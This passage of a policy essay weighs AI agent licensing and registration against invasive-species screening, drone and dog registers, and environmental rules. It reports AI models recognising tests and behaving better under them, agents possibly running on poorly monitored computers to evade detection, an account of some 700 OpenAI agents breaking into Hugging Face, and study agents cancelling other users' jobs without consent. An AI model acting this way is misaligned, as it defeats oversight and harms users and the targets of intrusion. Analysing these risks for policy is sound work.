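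The Weed Risk Assessment has done better in later trials. In 2008 Doria Gordon and colleagues reviewed its use in several parts of the world and found that it correctly identified about 90 per cent of major invaders and 70 per cent of harmless plants. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* lists Hawaii, Florida, the Czech Republic and Japan's Bonin Islands among the places where the assessment has worked. The US Department of Agriculture chose a different test that is better at recognising harmless plants.

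### When most rejections are mistakes

Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the species it rejects. Suppose importers propose 1,000 species, of which 20 would become harmful. The test rejects 90 per cent of the harmful species and 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Admitted | 2 | 882 | 884 |

The test classifies 900 of the 1,000 species correctly, but only 18 of its 116 rejections, or about 16 per cent, are correct. Harmless species are so much more common that the tenth of them that the test wrongly rejects far outnumber the harmful ones it catches. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect, the base rate being the share of harmful species among all those proposed.

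The test can still be worth using. It keeps out 18 of the 20 harmful species the country would otherwise admit, but it also keeps out 98 harmless ones, or about 5.4 for each harmful one. If running the test costs nothing, screening is worthwhile when the damage from one invasion is more than 5.4 times the value of a harmless species.

Smith did a similar calculation for Australia, with 20 weeds in every 1,000 imports and a test that was 85 per cent accurate for both weeds and harmless plants. Officials would reject 164 species, of which only 17 would have become weeds. For the test to be worth following, an invasion would have to cost nearly nine times as much as losing a harmless plant. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune (1999), in *When to ignore advice*, pressed this objection using decision theory, which compares the costs of the two kinds of mistake. If invasions aren't costly enough, a government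 would do better to ignore the test and let everything in. A later review, *Weed risk assessment: a way forward or a waste of time?*, concluded that such tests are usually not accurate enough, even after counting the costs and benefits of each decision.

Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, reached the opposite conclusion about Australia's programme. They found that the damage screening prevents is worth more than the trade it blocks. They used low estimates of the damage from invasions, according to *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006), so the true benefit may be larger. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites another economic analysis, which suggested that the system would pay for itself within ten years and save up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years. UC Davis'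 *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* reports that a study of imported reptiles and amphibians in the United States estimated a net benefit of $54,000 to $141,000 per species.

The two sides agree on the arithmetic but use different numbers. O'Donnell reports in *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study* that Keller and colleagues assumed just over 5 per cent of imports become invasive. At that rate, the test in the table would pay off if an invasion cost only about twice as much as a harmless species is worth. The rate is near the top of the range Smith considered, which was 2 to 5.6 per cent.

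The value of a harmless plant matters just as much, and it is often low. Smith cites a study of 463 grasses and legumes introduced to northern Australia as cattle feed. Thirteen per cent became weeds, while fewer than 1 per cent became useful without causing weed problems. A gardener who can't buy one flowering shrub can usually buy another, but once a new weed spreads, farmers may have to control it every year. In the 1990s, weed control cost Australian agriculture more than A$3.3 billion a year. Keller and colleagues therefore seem to have the stronger argument for plants.

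It is harder to say who would be right about AI agents, because nobody knows the base rate of harmful ones. If one agent in 10,000 were seriously harmful, the test in the table would reject about 1,100 harmless agents for each harmful one it stopped. If a harmless agent is worth $1,000 to its users, the test would do more good than harm only if a harmful one did more than about $1.1 million of damage on average. A model that helped someone spread a disease would easily do that much damage, but a shopping agent that ordered $9,600 of unwanted chairs would not. The base-rate effect therefore strengthens the case for reserving licences for catastrophic risks.

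Testing the rejected species again would reduce the waste. If officials put all 116 through a second, equally accurate test, they would keep out about 16 of the 18 harmful species and only 10 of the 98 harmless ones. Australia's "more information" category works somewhat like this. But the calculation holds only if the errors in the two tests are unrelated. Two examiners who put the same questions to an AI model would probably make the same mistakes, so the second test would add little.

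A plant's record in other countries also gives officials evidence that they may lack for AI. A species that has become a weed in one country is more likely to become one in another with a similar climate. If a new agent is built on a widely used model, other agents built on that model may have a record, but a new frontier model has not been used anywhere before. Plant scientists also have trouble assessing species with no record elsewhere. Lonsdale (2010) noted that nobody yet understood what makes a species invasive, although governments around the world were already adopting tests to predict it.

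### Releasing an insect on purpose

Governments are often most careful about organisms they release themselves. In biological control, scientists bring in a natural enemy to attack a pest. In 1889 American officials released an Australian beetle in California to eat an insect that was ruining the citrus crop, and the infestation was over by the end of the year. But a snail brought to Hawaii in the 1950s to eat pests drove some native snails to extinction. *Unsuccessful introduced biocontrol agents can act as pollinators of invasive weeds* contrasts Australia's release of a moth that controlled the prickly pear with its release of the cane toad, which is still harming native wildlife.

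Before an American release today, researchers list the native and commercial species that the new organism might attack. To assess an insect that eats a weed, they would choose plants with similar genes or chemistry. They then offer the insect these plants to see whether it feeds or lays eggs on them, which they call host range testing. The Department of Agriculture reviews the results with outside scientists, other agencies, Native American communities and the public. The whole process takes three to 15 years and costs $1 million to $2 million, according to Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?*

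The releases seem to have become safer. Scientists have found nearly 20 per cent of the weed-control organisms released before 1960 attacking species other than their targets, but only about 5 per cent of those released between 2009 and 2016. Better testing probably explains much of the drop, although scientists have also had at least 50 more years to detect attacks by the older ones.

But the extra caution can also keep out useful organisms. Researchers have identified several successful ones that would probably fail today's tests, and the number of new releases has fallen sharply. One reason is that a hungry insect in a cage may eat a plant that it would ignore in a field. *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* warns that such laboratory results lead officials to reject safe organisms. It adds that people may release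 organisms illegally if they see the official route as an obstacle. Any AI licence would carry a similar risk.

Doing nothing can be dangerous too. In 2005 a wasp reached Hawaii and began killing the native wiliwili tree, and scientists banked its seeds in case it died out. In 2008 they released a second wasp whose young eat the first, and the tree survived. The officials who approved the release had to compare its risks with the likely loss of the tree. Someone who reviews an AI system that finds software flaws should likewise consider what attackers will do while those flaws remain unrepaired.

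New Zealand's scientists monitor the organisms for years after release and survey the country for attacks on other species. They have found no major damage, but a few minor attacks showed them how to improve the tests. American researchers told Undark that such monitoring is too rare in the United States because money is hard to find once a pest is under control.

### Ships, arrivals and spare resources

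Checking each species proposed for import does not stop others from arriving by accident. Smith reports that about 18 per cent of Australia's major weeds are known to have arrived this way, and that the origin of another 36 per cent is unknown. Governments therefore also control pathways, the routes by which organisms travel.

The best example is ballast water. A ship with little cargo takes in water for stability and pumps it out when loading at another port. The water can contain larvae, algae and bacteria from the other side of the world. Zebra mussels probably reached North America's Great Lakes this way in the 1980s, and they now clog water pipes there.

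An international convention on ballast water took effect in 2017. At first, many ships could comply by replacing coastal water with water from the open ocean, normally at least 200 nautical miles from land. Coastal species rarely survive in the open ocean, and ocean species rarely survive in port. Ships now generally have to treat the water, for example with filters and ultraviolet light. Each cubic metre they discharge must contain fewer than ten living organisms measuring 0.05 millimetres or more, with further limits for smaller organisms and microbes. Inspectors don't have to identify any species or predict what it would do.

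There is good evidence that pathway control can work. Canada, from 2006, and the United States, from 2008, required ocean-going ships to flush even nearly empty ballast tanks with salt water before entering the Great Lakes. Officials did not have to assess individual species. Anthony Ricciardi and Hugh MacIsaac reported in 2022 that the rate of new invasions had since fallen by about 85 per cent. This compares two periods, so other changes may have contributed, and some recent arrivals may still be undiscovered.

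The rules work partly because reducing the number of arrivals makes an invasion less likely. If each animal that arrives has a 1 per cent chance of founding a population, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99 per cent with 500 arrivals but less than 10 per cent with ten. The risk from a small number is often even lower than this calculation suggests, because a lone animal may never find a mate. A rule can therefore prevent most invasions without stopping every arrival.

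Conditions at the destination matter as well. Mark Davis, Philip Grime and Ken Thompson proposed in 2000 that a plant community becomes easier to invade whenever it has more light, water or nutrients than the resident plants are using. The residents may use less, for example after a fire or heavy grazing, or the supply may suddenly grow, as when fertiliser washes into a meadow. Invading seeds must also arrive while the resources are spare, which would explain why the same meadow can resist a weed one year and not the next. In a later experiment, Davis and Melissa Pelsor found that a change in water supply lasting only a week could affect an invasion's success up to a year later.

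If this theory is right, the Weed Risk Assessment can give only part of the answer, because no species has a fixed level of risk. *Weed risk assessment*, from New Zealand's Department of Conservation, similarly notes that a plant can cause major problems in one area and few in another. Land managers can apply the theory by replanting quickly after a fire or keeping fertiliser out of streams, but they can't prevent every storm or wet spring. The theory is less helpful for deciding which species to fear most.

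An AI agent also needs resources to do harm, such as computing power, money and access to accounts, so some lawyers have proposed treating agents as an ecosystem. But controlling pathways and habitats, like checking each newcomer, takes money and staff. In 2023, McGeoch, Ordonez and colleagues found that many countries had little or no funding to prevent or control invasions (*Governance and Policy Options for the Management of Biological Invasions*).

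### Pythons and abandoned machines

Burmese pythons became established in southern Florida after pet owners or breeders released them, probably before 1985. They have few natural enemies there. Stone and Stone cite research finding that raccoon and opossum numbers in the Everglades have fallen by 99 per cent. Since 2017 a state programme has paid hunters by the hour, plus at least $50 for each python over four feet long and $200 for each nest. Florida added the snake to a list of high-risk reptiles in 2021, when it had already been established for decades.

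Kerri Lynn Stone, a law professor, and Joshua Stone, a lawyer who also works for an AI security company, think abandoned AI devices could cause a similar problem. They are concerned more with devices that act in the physical world than with chatbots. A self-driving taxi, for example, might earn enough in fares to keep charging itself after its owner died or went out of business. If it then hurt someone, there might be nobody to sue, just as Florida can't sue the unknown people who released the first snakes.

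They propose licensing the inventor, each design, the manufacturer, anyone who imports or owns a risky device, and each individual device, which would have a tag. The inventor might have to build in an off switch, or use parts that wear out so that the machine eventually stops by itself.

The proposal's most useful idea is a refundable licence fee for each device, based on how hard the device would be to find and capture later. The state would hold the fee, like a bottle deposit, and return some or all of it when the owner disposed of the device properly. If the owner abandoned the device, whoever captured it would get the money. This avoids a common problem with bounties, which can tempt people to breed the pest, because an owner who abandoned a delivery robot and then turned it in would get back only the deposit.

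The state also needs a way to tell when someone has abandoned a device. Stone and Stone suggest that an agency could ask the owner to give the device an instruction, and treat it as abandoned if it didn't obey in time. The agency might check a dangerous machine daily or even continuously. A provider could do something similar with software by asking the café owner each month whether she still wanted her shopping agent, and suspending it if she didn't reply. This check would not detect a hijacked agent that still obeyed her while also working for a thief.

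Stone and Stone concede that abandoned AI is not yet causing noticeable harm, so their case rests on the comparison with plants and animals. They call Florida's python bounties "somewhat effective" but describe the campaign against the snakes as a losing battle. This example supports acting early more than it supports relying on hunters later. Five levels of licensing might suit an armed drone but would be a heavy requirement for a robot lawnmower.

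### Where the comparison fails

An AI agent can multiply much faster than a python, which needs a mate and several years to breed. The agent needs only someone to copy its software. But each copy needs a computer to run on, and somebody normally pays for it, so a harmful agent might both spread and disappear faster than a weed. The speed of copying makes a screening error more serious, since one harmful model that gets past the examiners could soon be running in millions of places.

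Organisms change much more slowly than AI models. Biologists worry that an insect released to eat one plant will evolve to eat another. Such an insect may gradually accept a close relative of its usual food, but researchers told Undark that they knew of no case in which one had switched to something entirely different. AI firms keep retraining their models and adding tools. A list of permitted plants can stay useful for decades because officials can tell from a species' name roughly what they are admitting. A list of permitted agents would have to name each version and the tools it could use, and many entries would soon be out of date.

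AI agents are usually easier to control than wild pythons, which feed themselves and have no owner. Most agents run on an account in somebody's name and stop when that person stops paying. Officials can also demand records from the company that hosts an agent. The comparison fits best when an agent can pay its own costs, like the abandoned taxi, or when it runs on stolen computing power.

The biggest difference for policy is probably that hosted agents are easier to recall than plants. Countries rarely manage to remove a weed once it has spread widely, which is the main reason to keep out a suspicious plant. A provider can often shut down every copy of a hosted agent within minutes. Suppose an average harmless agent is worth $20,000 to its users and a harmful one does $50,000 of damage before its provider stops it. The damage is 2.5 times the value, well below the 5.4 that would justify the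 test in the table. If nobody could stop the agent and it did $500,000 of damage, the ratio would be 25 and the test would easily be justified. Model weights that strangers have downloaded are much more like seeds, so the strict approach to plants is a better guide for open release than for hosted agents.

Finally, an AI system, unlike a plant, may recognise a test and behave better during it than afterwards, so testers may miss dangers. Caged insects may also behave unnaturally, but usually by eating more kinds of plant than they would in the wild, which causes false alarms. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit. AI models might do something similar without being programmed to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could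 often tell a test from real use, though less reliably than people could.

If half of the 20 harmful entrants in the table recognised the test and behaved well, examiners would reject only nine of them and would still reject 98 harmless ones. Eleven harmful entrants would get in instead of two, probably including the more capable ones. Examiners could reduce the problem by posing as ordinary customers once an agent was on the market, as mystery shoppers do, but by then the agent would already be dealing with real customers.

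## What can be done about AI agents that are never registered?

An authority can register or test an AI agent only if somebody submits it, and the people most likely to do harm have the least reason to do so. A fraudster whose agent buys furniture with stolen cards won't put his name in a register that the police can search. But criminals would probably own only a small share of unregistered agents, and a government can reach many of the other owners.

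### Who would stay off the register

Careless users would probably be the largest group with unregistered agents. An employee might give an agent access to company files without telling anyone, or a company might buy software without knowing that it contains an agent. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026 with such cases in mind, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). They said organisations often can't tell how many unauthorised agents are on their networks, who created them or what they can access. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. That is much less than a licence, although Gottheimer said the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent". Standards may be enough for careless users, since most would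 register an agent or switch it off once told to.

People and firms that run open-weight models on their own computers have no provider to register an agent for them. Many are hobbyists, or businesses that want to keep their data in-house. They might fill in a free and simple registration form, but nobody would notice if they didn't.

A foreign provider may be obeying the law of its own country when it sells an unregistered agent. Criminals will either not register or register under a stolen name. A false entry could be worse for the furniture dealer than no entry, because it might make him less careful.

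Some agents may have no principal who could register them. For example, an owner might die while the agent's account still has money in it. Hadfield and colleagues are more concerned that an agent might one day run itself on poorly monitored computers to avoid detection.

### Making the other party check

Hadfield would deal with unregistered agents by requiring buyers and counterparties to check registration. American employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country, as do banks if they don't check that a business customer has registered with the state. Hadfield would similarly penalise commercial buyers of AI models who don't check that the models are registered. If the dealer sold chairs to an unregistered agent, he could be penalised even if the café owner paid for them.

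The state then doesn't have to find the agent. An agent that can't buy or sell anything is worth little to an honest owner, so the owner has a reason to register it. The duty also affects foreign providers. A provider might ignore an American fine, but it would lose its American business customers if they faced fines for using it.

The same check makes revoking registration work as an off-switch, even for software on a computer that officials can't reach. Hadfield would also let officials suspend a model if its developer had not tested for a dangerous ability that a rival had reported.

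The speed of the switch depends on how often people check the registry. If a marketplace checks once a month, an agent could keep trading there for weeks after losing its registration. The law would also have to say what dealers should do when the registry is offline. If they had to refuse every agent, one technical fault could halt all trade by agents, but if they could accept agents without checking, fraudsters would wait for a fault or cause one.

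This duty to check registration would work much better on careless owners than on criminals. Suppose nine in ten dealers check. An unregistered shopping agent could then use only a tenth of the shops, which would make it nearly useless, so an honest owner would register it. A fraudster needs only one dealer who doesn't check, and there would still be many.

Hadfield's comparison with employment supports the same conclusion. American employers have had to check their workers' papers since 1986, yet several million people still work in the country without permission. Some use borrowed documents, and an employer who is short of staff has little reason to look closely. A dealer with 120 chairs to sell would likewise have little reason to question an agent's doubtful registration.

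Hadfield left open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to check that the model is registered. She noted that open models were then much smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below the frontier. The best open models now easily outperform GPT-4, which makes the question more pressing. Suspending such a model would stop only the firms that obey the law, because the others would still have working copies.

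### Where a check could sit

Banks run stricter checks than most employers, partly because there are few banks and regulators supervise them closely. It would therefore make sense to put the duty to check on a small number of large companies before extending it to smaller businesses such as furniture dealers.

| Who checks | Which unregistered agents it would stop | Which it would miss |
|---|---|---|
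| Large online platforms, as Warner's bill would allow | Careless users' agents, and those of foreign providers that want American customers | Agents that control a web browser and pass for a person |
| Banks and card companies | Most agents that buy or sell | Agents that use cryptocurrency or a stolen card |
| Companies that host agents or rent out AI chips | Agents without a principal, and criminals who need a lot of computing power | Agents on their owner's hardware, on a lax foreign host or on a hijacked computer |
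| An organisation, on its own network | Agents that employees or suppliers brought in without permission | Everything outside the network |

The hosting check is the most promising option for agents without a principal, since every agent has to run on a computer. An agent that runs on an ordinary laptop would escape this check, and the models that fit on a laptop keep improving.

All four checks depend on the agent asking for something. An agent that floods a florist's website with requests doesn't need an account there. The florist could block all unregistered software, but until the owners of most harmless software had registered it, she would also block search engines and price-comparison sites that bring her customers. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human.

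### What happened with drones and dogs

Governments have tried to register other cheap things that ordinary people own in large numbers. Since December 2015, Americans have had to register any drone that weighs more than 0.55 pounds. Registration costs $5 and requires a short online form. In a study included in the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the National Academy of Public Administration estimated that owners had failed to register between 110,000 and 220,000 recreational drones. Compliance looks high, since that is only about 6 to 11 per cent of the 1.94 million drones in its calculation.

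The estimate is shaky, however, because the FAA didn't track compliance and assumed that businesses had registered every commercial drone. The FAA itself estimated that Americans had bought more than 600,000 commercial drones in 2016 alone, but the register held only about 400,000 in early 2020.

Drone owners also have to renew their registration every three years. McNabb (2021), in *FAA Drone Registration Down by 50%*, reports that the total fell from 1,746,248 to 873,144 between December 2020 and January 2021. An analysis in DroneXL (2021) linked the drop to the renewal rule, and put the drop at 60 per cent for recreational registrations and 27 per cent for commercial ones. Some owners probably didn't know they had to renew. Others had presumably stopped flying long before, which would mean the register had included many unused drones. The total has not recovered, and stood at 837,513 in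 November 2025, according to the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025). A register of agents would probably go out of date faster, since people abandon software more readily than a drone they paid for.

Even a complete register doesn't help if nobody can match an entry to what they are looking at. In 2018 the FAA recorded 2,428 drone events, most of them unconfirmed, and obtained information about the operator in only 77. An airline pilot can't read the registration number on a passing drone. The FAA therefore now requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, known as Remote ID. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA’s Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting one during the study.

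*Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) comes from ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA. The study's receivers recorded a drone hitting a skyscraper in Indianapolis. The researchers could identify the drone's model from its broadcast, but could not tell why it crashed. They also noted that they had no valid way to tell from a broadcast what a flight is for. An AI agent's ID would likewise not show what the agent is being used for.

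The people who need a register must also be able to use it. When the National Academy did its study, a police officer had to phone one of 13 FAA agents to get the name of a drone's owner. The local police forces that federal auditors later contacted knew little about Remote ID, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024). GAO also reports that the FAA did not show officers how to look up nearby drones in an app until a conference in March 2026.

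Compliance with dog licensing is usually much worse. The Virginia Department of Health's *Companion Animal Licensing Procedures Study Group Report* (2017) cites a rate of 57 per cent across nine localities, with individual rates from 28 to 85 per cent. Owners had licensed about 15 per cent of dogs in one US county in 2018, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Dogs, Taxes, And Choices*, and about 14 per cent in San Francisco in early 2021, according to The Potrero View's *Few San Franciscans License Their Dogs*. Bykofsky (2018) reported a figure below 5 per cent in Philadelphia.

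These rates are rough, because nobody counts dogs. When the UNC School of Government found that programmes in North Carolina licensed about 25 per cent of cats and dogs, it estimated the number of animals from the number of people. But the rates are so low that better counting would hardly change the conclusion. Cost doesn't explain the low rates, since a licence averages about $10 a year. The Kennel Club, a British dog owners' organisation, points out that a high fee discourages owners, while a low one doesn't cover the cost of running the scheme.

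Checking registrations against other records seems to help. According to CBS Sacramento's *Sacramento Changes Lead To More Licensed Pets*, owners had licensed only 13 per cent of the city's pets before officials began using vaccination records to find and warn the other owners, and more of them then complied. Virginia's local treasurers, however, said that pursuing owners who had vaccinated a dog but not licensed it often wasn't worth the effort.

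It would be easier to register agents at the start, before their owners could forget to do it. For drones, the National Academy suggested that the FAA explore a software lock that would keep a new drone on the ground until its owner confirmed it was registered, but the FAA disagreed with the suggestion. An AI provider could go further and register each agent automatically when a customer first switched it on, so careless users wouldn't have to do anything.

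The compliance rate also determines how much the police can infer when an agent is missing from the register. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million agents are harmful, and that none of the harmful ones are registered.

| Share of harmless agents on the register | Unregistered agents | Harmful share of the unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 850,150 | 1 in 850 |
| 95 per cent | 50,950 | 1 in 51 |
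| 99.9 per cent | 1,999 | 1 in 2 |

A register can help find criminals who never register their agents, but only if nearly everyone else registers theirs. Automatic registration by providers might achieve that, but forms that individuals have to remember to fill in probably wouldn't.

### Tracing the agents that attacked Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack had begun before the disclosure, so it took more than five days from its start to identify the attacker. Neither company had given the exact date of the attack when Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more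 details* (2026) came out on 24 July.

A register would probably not have identified the agents any sooner. The internal research model would not have been on a register of released models, because OpenAI never intended to release it (OpenAI, 2026). A register of agents would probably have left the agents out too, since they were not supposed to deal with anyone outside the company. Even if they had been registered, a duty to verify agents' IDs would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents broke in rather than dealing with it as a counterparty, and so had no occasion to show an ID.

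Two simpler measures might have helped. If the government had kept a list of emergency contacts at frontier developers, as McKernon and colleagues proposed, officials could have asked every listed company on the first day to search its logs. Separate identifiers for each running copy, kept in OpenAI's logs, might also have revealed the scale of the attack sooner. A victim needs to know how many agents are attacking to tell whether all of them have stopped. Early accounts suggested one or two agents, but METR later found about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

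This was also an easy case, because the agents belonged to a well-known company that kept logs and came forward. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity, though The Record wrote that it was unclear whether the company would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. Hadfield and colleagues warn that a criminal would hide the evidence, and that an agent without a principal would have nobody to come forward for it. They are right, but criminals' agents and agents without principals are also the least likely to be registered. The case is therefore a better argument for compulsory logs and emergency contacts at laboratories than for registering agents when they are created.

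### A record of what people do

A register of agents also identifies the people behind them. The café owner's agent might book her medical appointments, write to a divorce lawyer and donate to a political party. Her entry need not mention any of this, but if every counterparty had to query the registry before dealing with her agent, the registry would build up a record of whom the agent dealt with and when. Hadfield's duty to verify would therefore make surveillance easier than a register alone would. The danger is greatest under a government that jails its critics, though any government may find new uses for such a record.

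Hadfield and colleagues recognise the problem, and compare an agent's ID to a passport, which can reveal where its holder has been. They want registries to collect little data, under clear rules about who may use it and for what purpose. Together with pseudonymous identifiers and escrow, these limits would protect the café owner fairly well from dealers and advertisers. They would protect her less from the state, because the strength of a legal process depends on the courts that run it, and a later government could loosen the rules once the data existed.

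The optional checks in the workshop's design are better for privacy, but they conflict with the compulsory check that Hadfield proposes elsewhere. Revoking an agent's registration can't work as an off-switch if those who deal with the agent can choose not to check whether it is registered.

As a technical compromise, the registry could give each agent a signed certificate that expires after a day. The dealer could check the signature without contacting the registry, so the registry would not learn where the agent had been, but an agent that lost its registration could go on trading for up to 24 hours. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, faced the same choice. In 2025 it stopped answering live queries about whether its certificates were still valid, mainly because the queries could reveal which sites people visited. A day's delay seems acceptable when an agent is buying chairs,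 but a live check is easier to justify before it opens a bank account or rents a large number of chips, because these transactions happen less often and already leave a record.

Thieves would want the data too. The drone register holds little more than contact details, but the FAA refused to give local police direct access because some owners were children. In 2020, government auditors found weak security controls in the system.

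A government could avoid much of this by registering only the agents of companies and public bodies. The café owner's medical appointments would then stay out of the register, but a fraudster would claim that his agent was personal. Personal agents would therefore still have to be registered before they could open a bank account, place a large order on credit or rent a data centre.

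## Would changing the environment work better than certifying each agent?

Registers and licences deal with agents one at a time and miss any that nobody submits. Some researchers would rather change the conditions that all agents operate under, so that misconduct is no longer worthwhile, even for agents nobody has examined. Canada and the United States did something similar when they required ships to flush their ballast tanks instead of assessing each species in the water.

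### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Agents are numerous, cheap to copy and changeable after testing.
2. An agent's conduct depends partly on what its surroundings reward.
3. One change to those surroundings reaches every agent that enters them.

If all three hold, a regulator should prevent more harm per dollar by changing the surroundings than by certifying each agent.

The first premise is easy to defend, since agents can copy themselves, split and merge. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article, adds that even a "single" agent today is often several instances built on different models. Suppose each of a million agents has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10,000 of damage in a year, for an expected total of $10 million. Certifying them at $50 each would cost $50 million, five times the damage it could prevent. A spending limit that cost banks $2 million and halved the damage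 would prevent $5 million in losses.

But this argument applies only to certifying agents, not models. If the million agents run on 20 models, an examiner could test all 20 for the same $2 million, at $100,000 each. The tests would work as well as the spending limit if they also prevented half the damage. They may prevent less, since many faults come from how a firm sets up its agent.

The second premise is more doubtful, because a fine or a lost sale affects the agent's owner. The agent's model usually stays the same afterward, including in new copies. In Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan writes that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". She argues in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that for two thousand years the law has reached non-human legal persons, from Roman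 corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, through human officeholders who could be found and replaced. Kolt (2026) adds that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with agents that make decisions very quickly and in ways nobody can interpret.

Rajagopalan's remark is a little too strong. Developers train models with rewards, and a model that has learned to pursue high scores may also pursue a reward described in its instructions. An owner who loses money can also change the agent or switch it off. But a new incentive may have no effect on an agent that has no owner and that nobody has trained to care about the reward.

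The third premise holds only for agents that operate where the rule applies. A spending limit doesn't affect an agent that floods a florist's website with requests. A badly designed rule also affects everyone, whereas an examiner's mistake about one agent affects only that agent's users.

Even if all three premises hold, reducing total harm isn't enough where a single failure would be a catastrophe. If two of the million agents could each help start an epidemic, a change that halved misconduct would still leave one, on average. The argument is therefore much stronger for bad orders, spam and petty fraud than for the dangers that the American licensing bills address.

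### Two experiments on teams of agents

Two experiments from 2026 tested how much an agent's environment affects its behaviour. Both came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and the first used only Anthropic's models.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000. No program could do both on the test set, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 patients in that set, 28 had sepsis, and treating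 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. The table shows how far the teams fell short of a single agent on safety.

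| Model | Sepsis task (percentage points) | News task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. An examiner who tested it alone, or in a team on the news task, would have had no warning of how its team would treat sepsis patients.

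Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points, slightly more than the 24 points that separated a team from a single agent. On the news task, a lead alone made almost no difference on average. The most reliable remedy was to combine a lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which closed about two-thirds of the gap on the news task and all of it on the sepsis task.

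The likely cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, and less often tried to fix it when they saw it missing cases. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these behaviours, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. On the news task it shrank only from 12 to 10, so that gap probably had another cause. The researchers assigned the team designs at random but not the behaviours, so this part of the analysis can't prove what caused the gap.

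*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people, which is closer to the open internet. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings, in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In each scenario, the study compared one agent that served everybody (a coordinator) with a team in which each user had their own agent. It used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, normally with 20 runs per scenario for each arrangement.

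The teams did worse in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result as a coordinator but 30 per cent as a team whose members could message one another. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The OpenAI and Alibaba agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent four to seven times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so rewarding only the group's total might have encouraged it.

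Different settings needed different remedies. A team lead helped with the computing budget, while in the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator.

For group orders, the best remedy was a change to the platform. Agents often placed the final order before they had read a message containing another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs in which Opus 5 had ignored a request. The agents honoured the request 45.5 per cent of the time with nothing changed, and 73.1 per cent of the time when the platform blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

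These results support the view that an agent's environment affects its behavior, since the same model behaved very differently when its role, its instructions or the platform changed. But neither experiment paid or punished an agent, so the results are better evidence for assigning responsibility and building checks into platforms than for offering rewards.

### Brin's rival AIs

David Brin wants to rely on rewards. In Wired's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he rejects three forms that people expect AI to take. In the first, a few companies or governments control all the powerful AIs, which he compares to feudalism. In the second, AIs copy themselves and spread without limit, which he calls chaos. In the third, they merge into one all-powerful machine that would be a despot.

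Brin proposes a fourth form, in which AIs are separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered name and a physical home, a piece of memory in one computer, though it could do most of its work elsewhere. Customers and rivals could contact the home to check the AI's identity, and refuse to deal with any AI that failed the check. A weaker AI could do without a home if a stronger one vouched for it.

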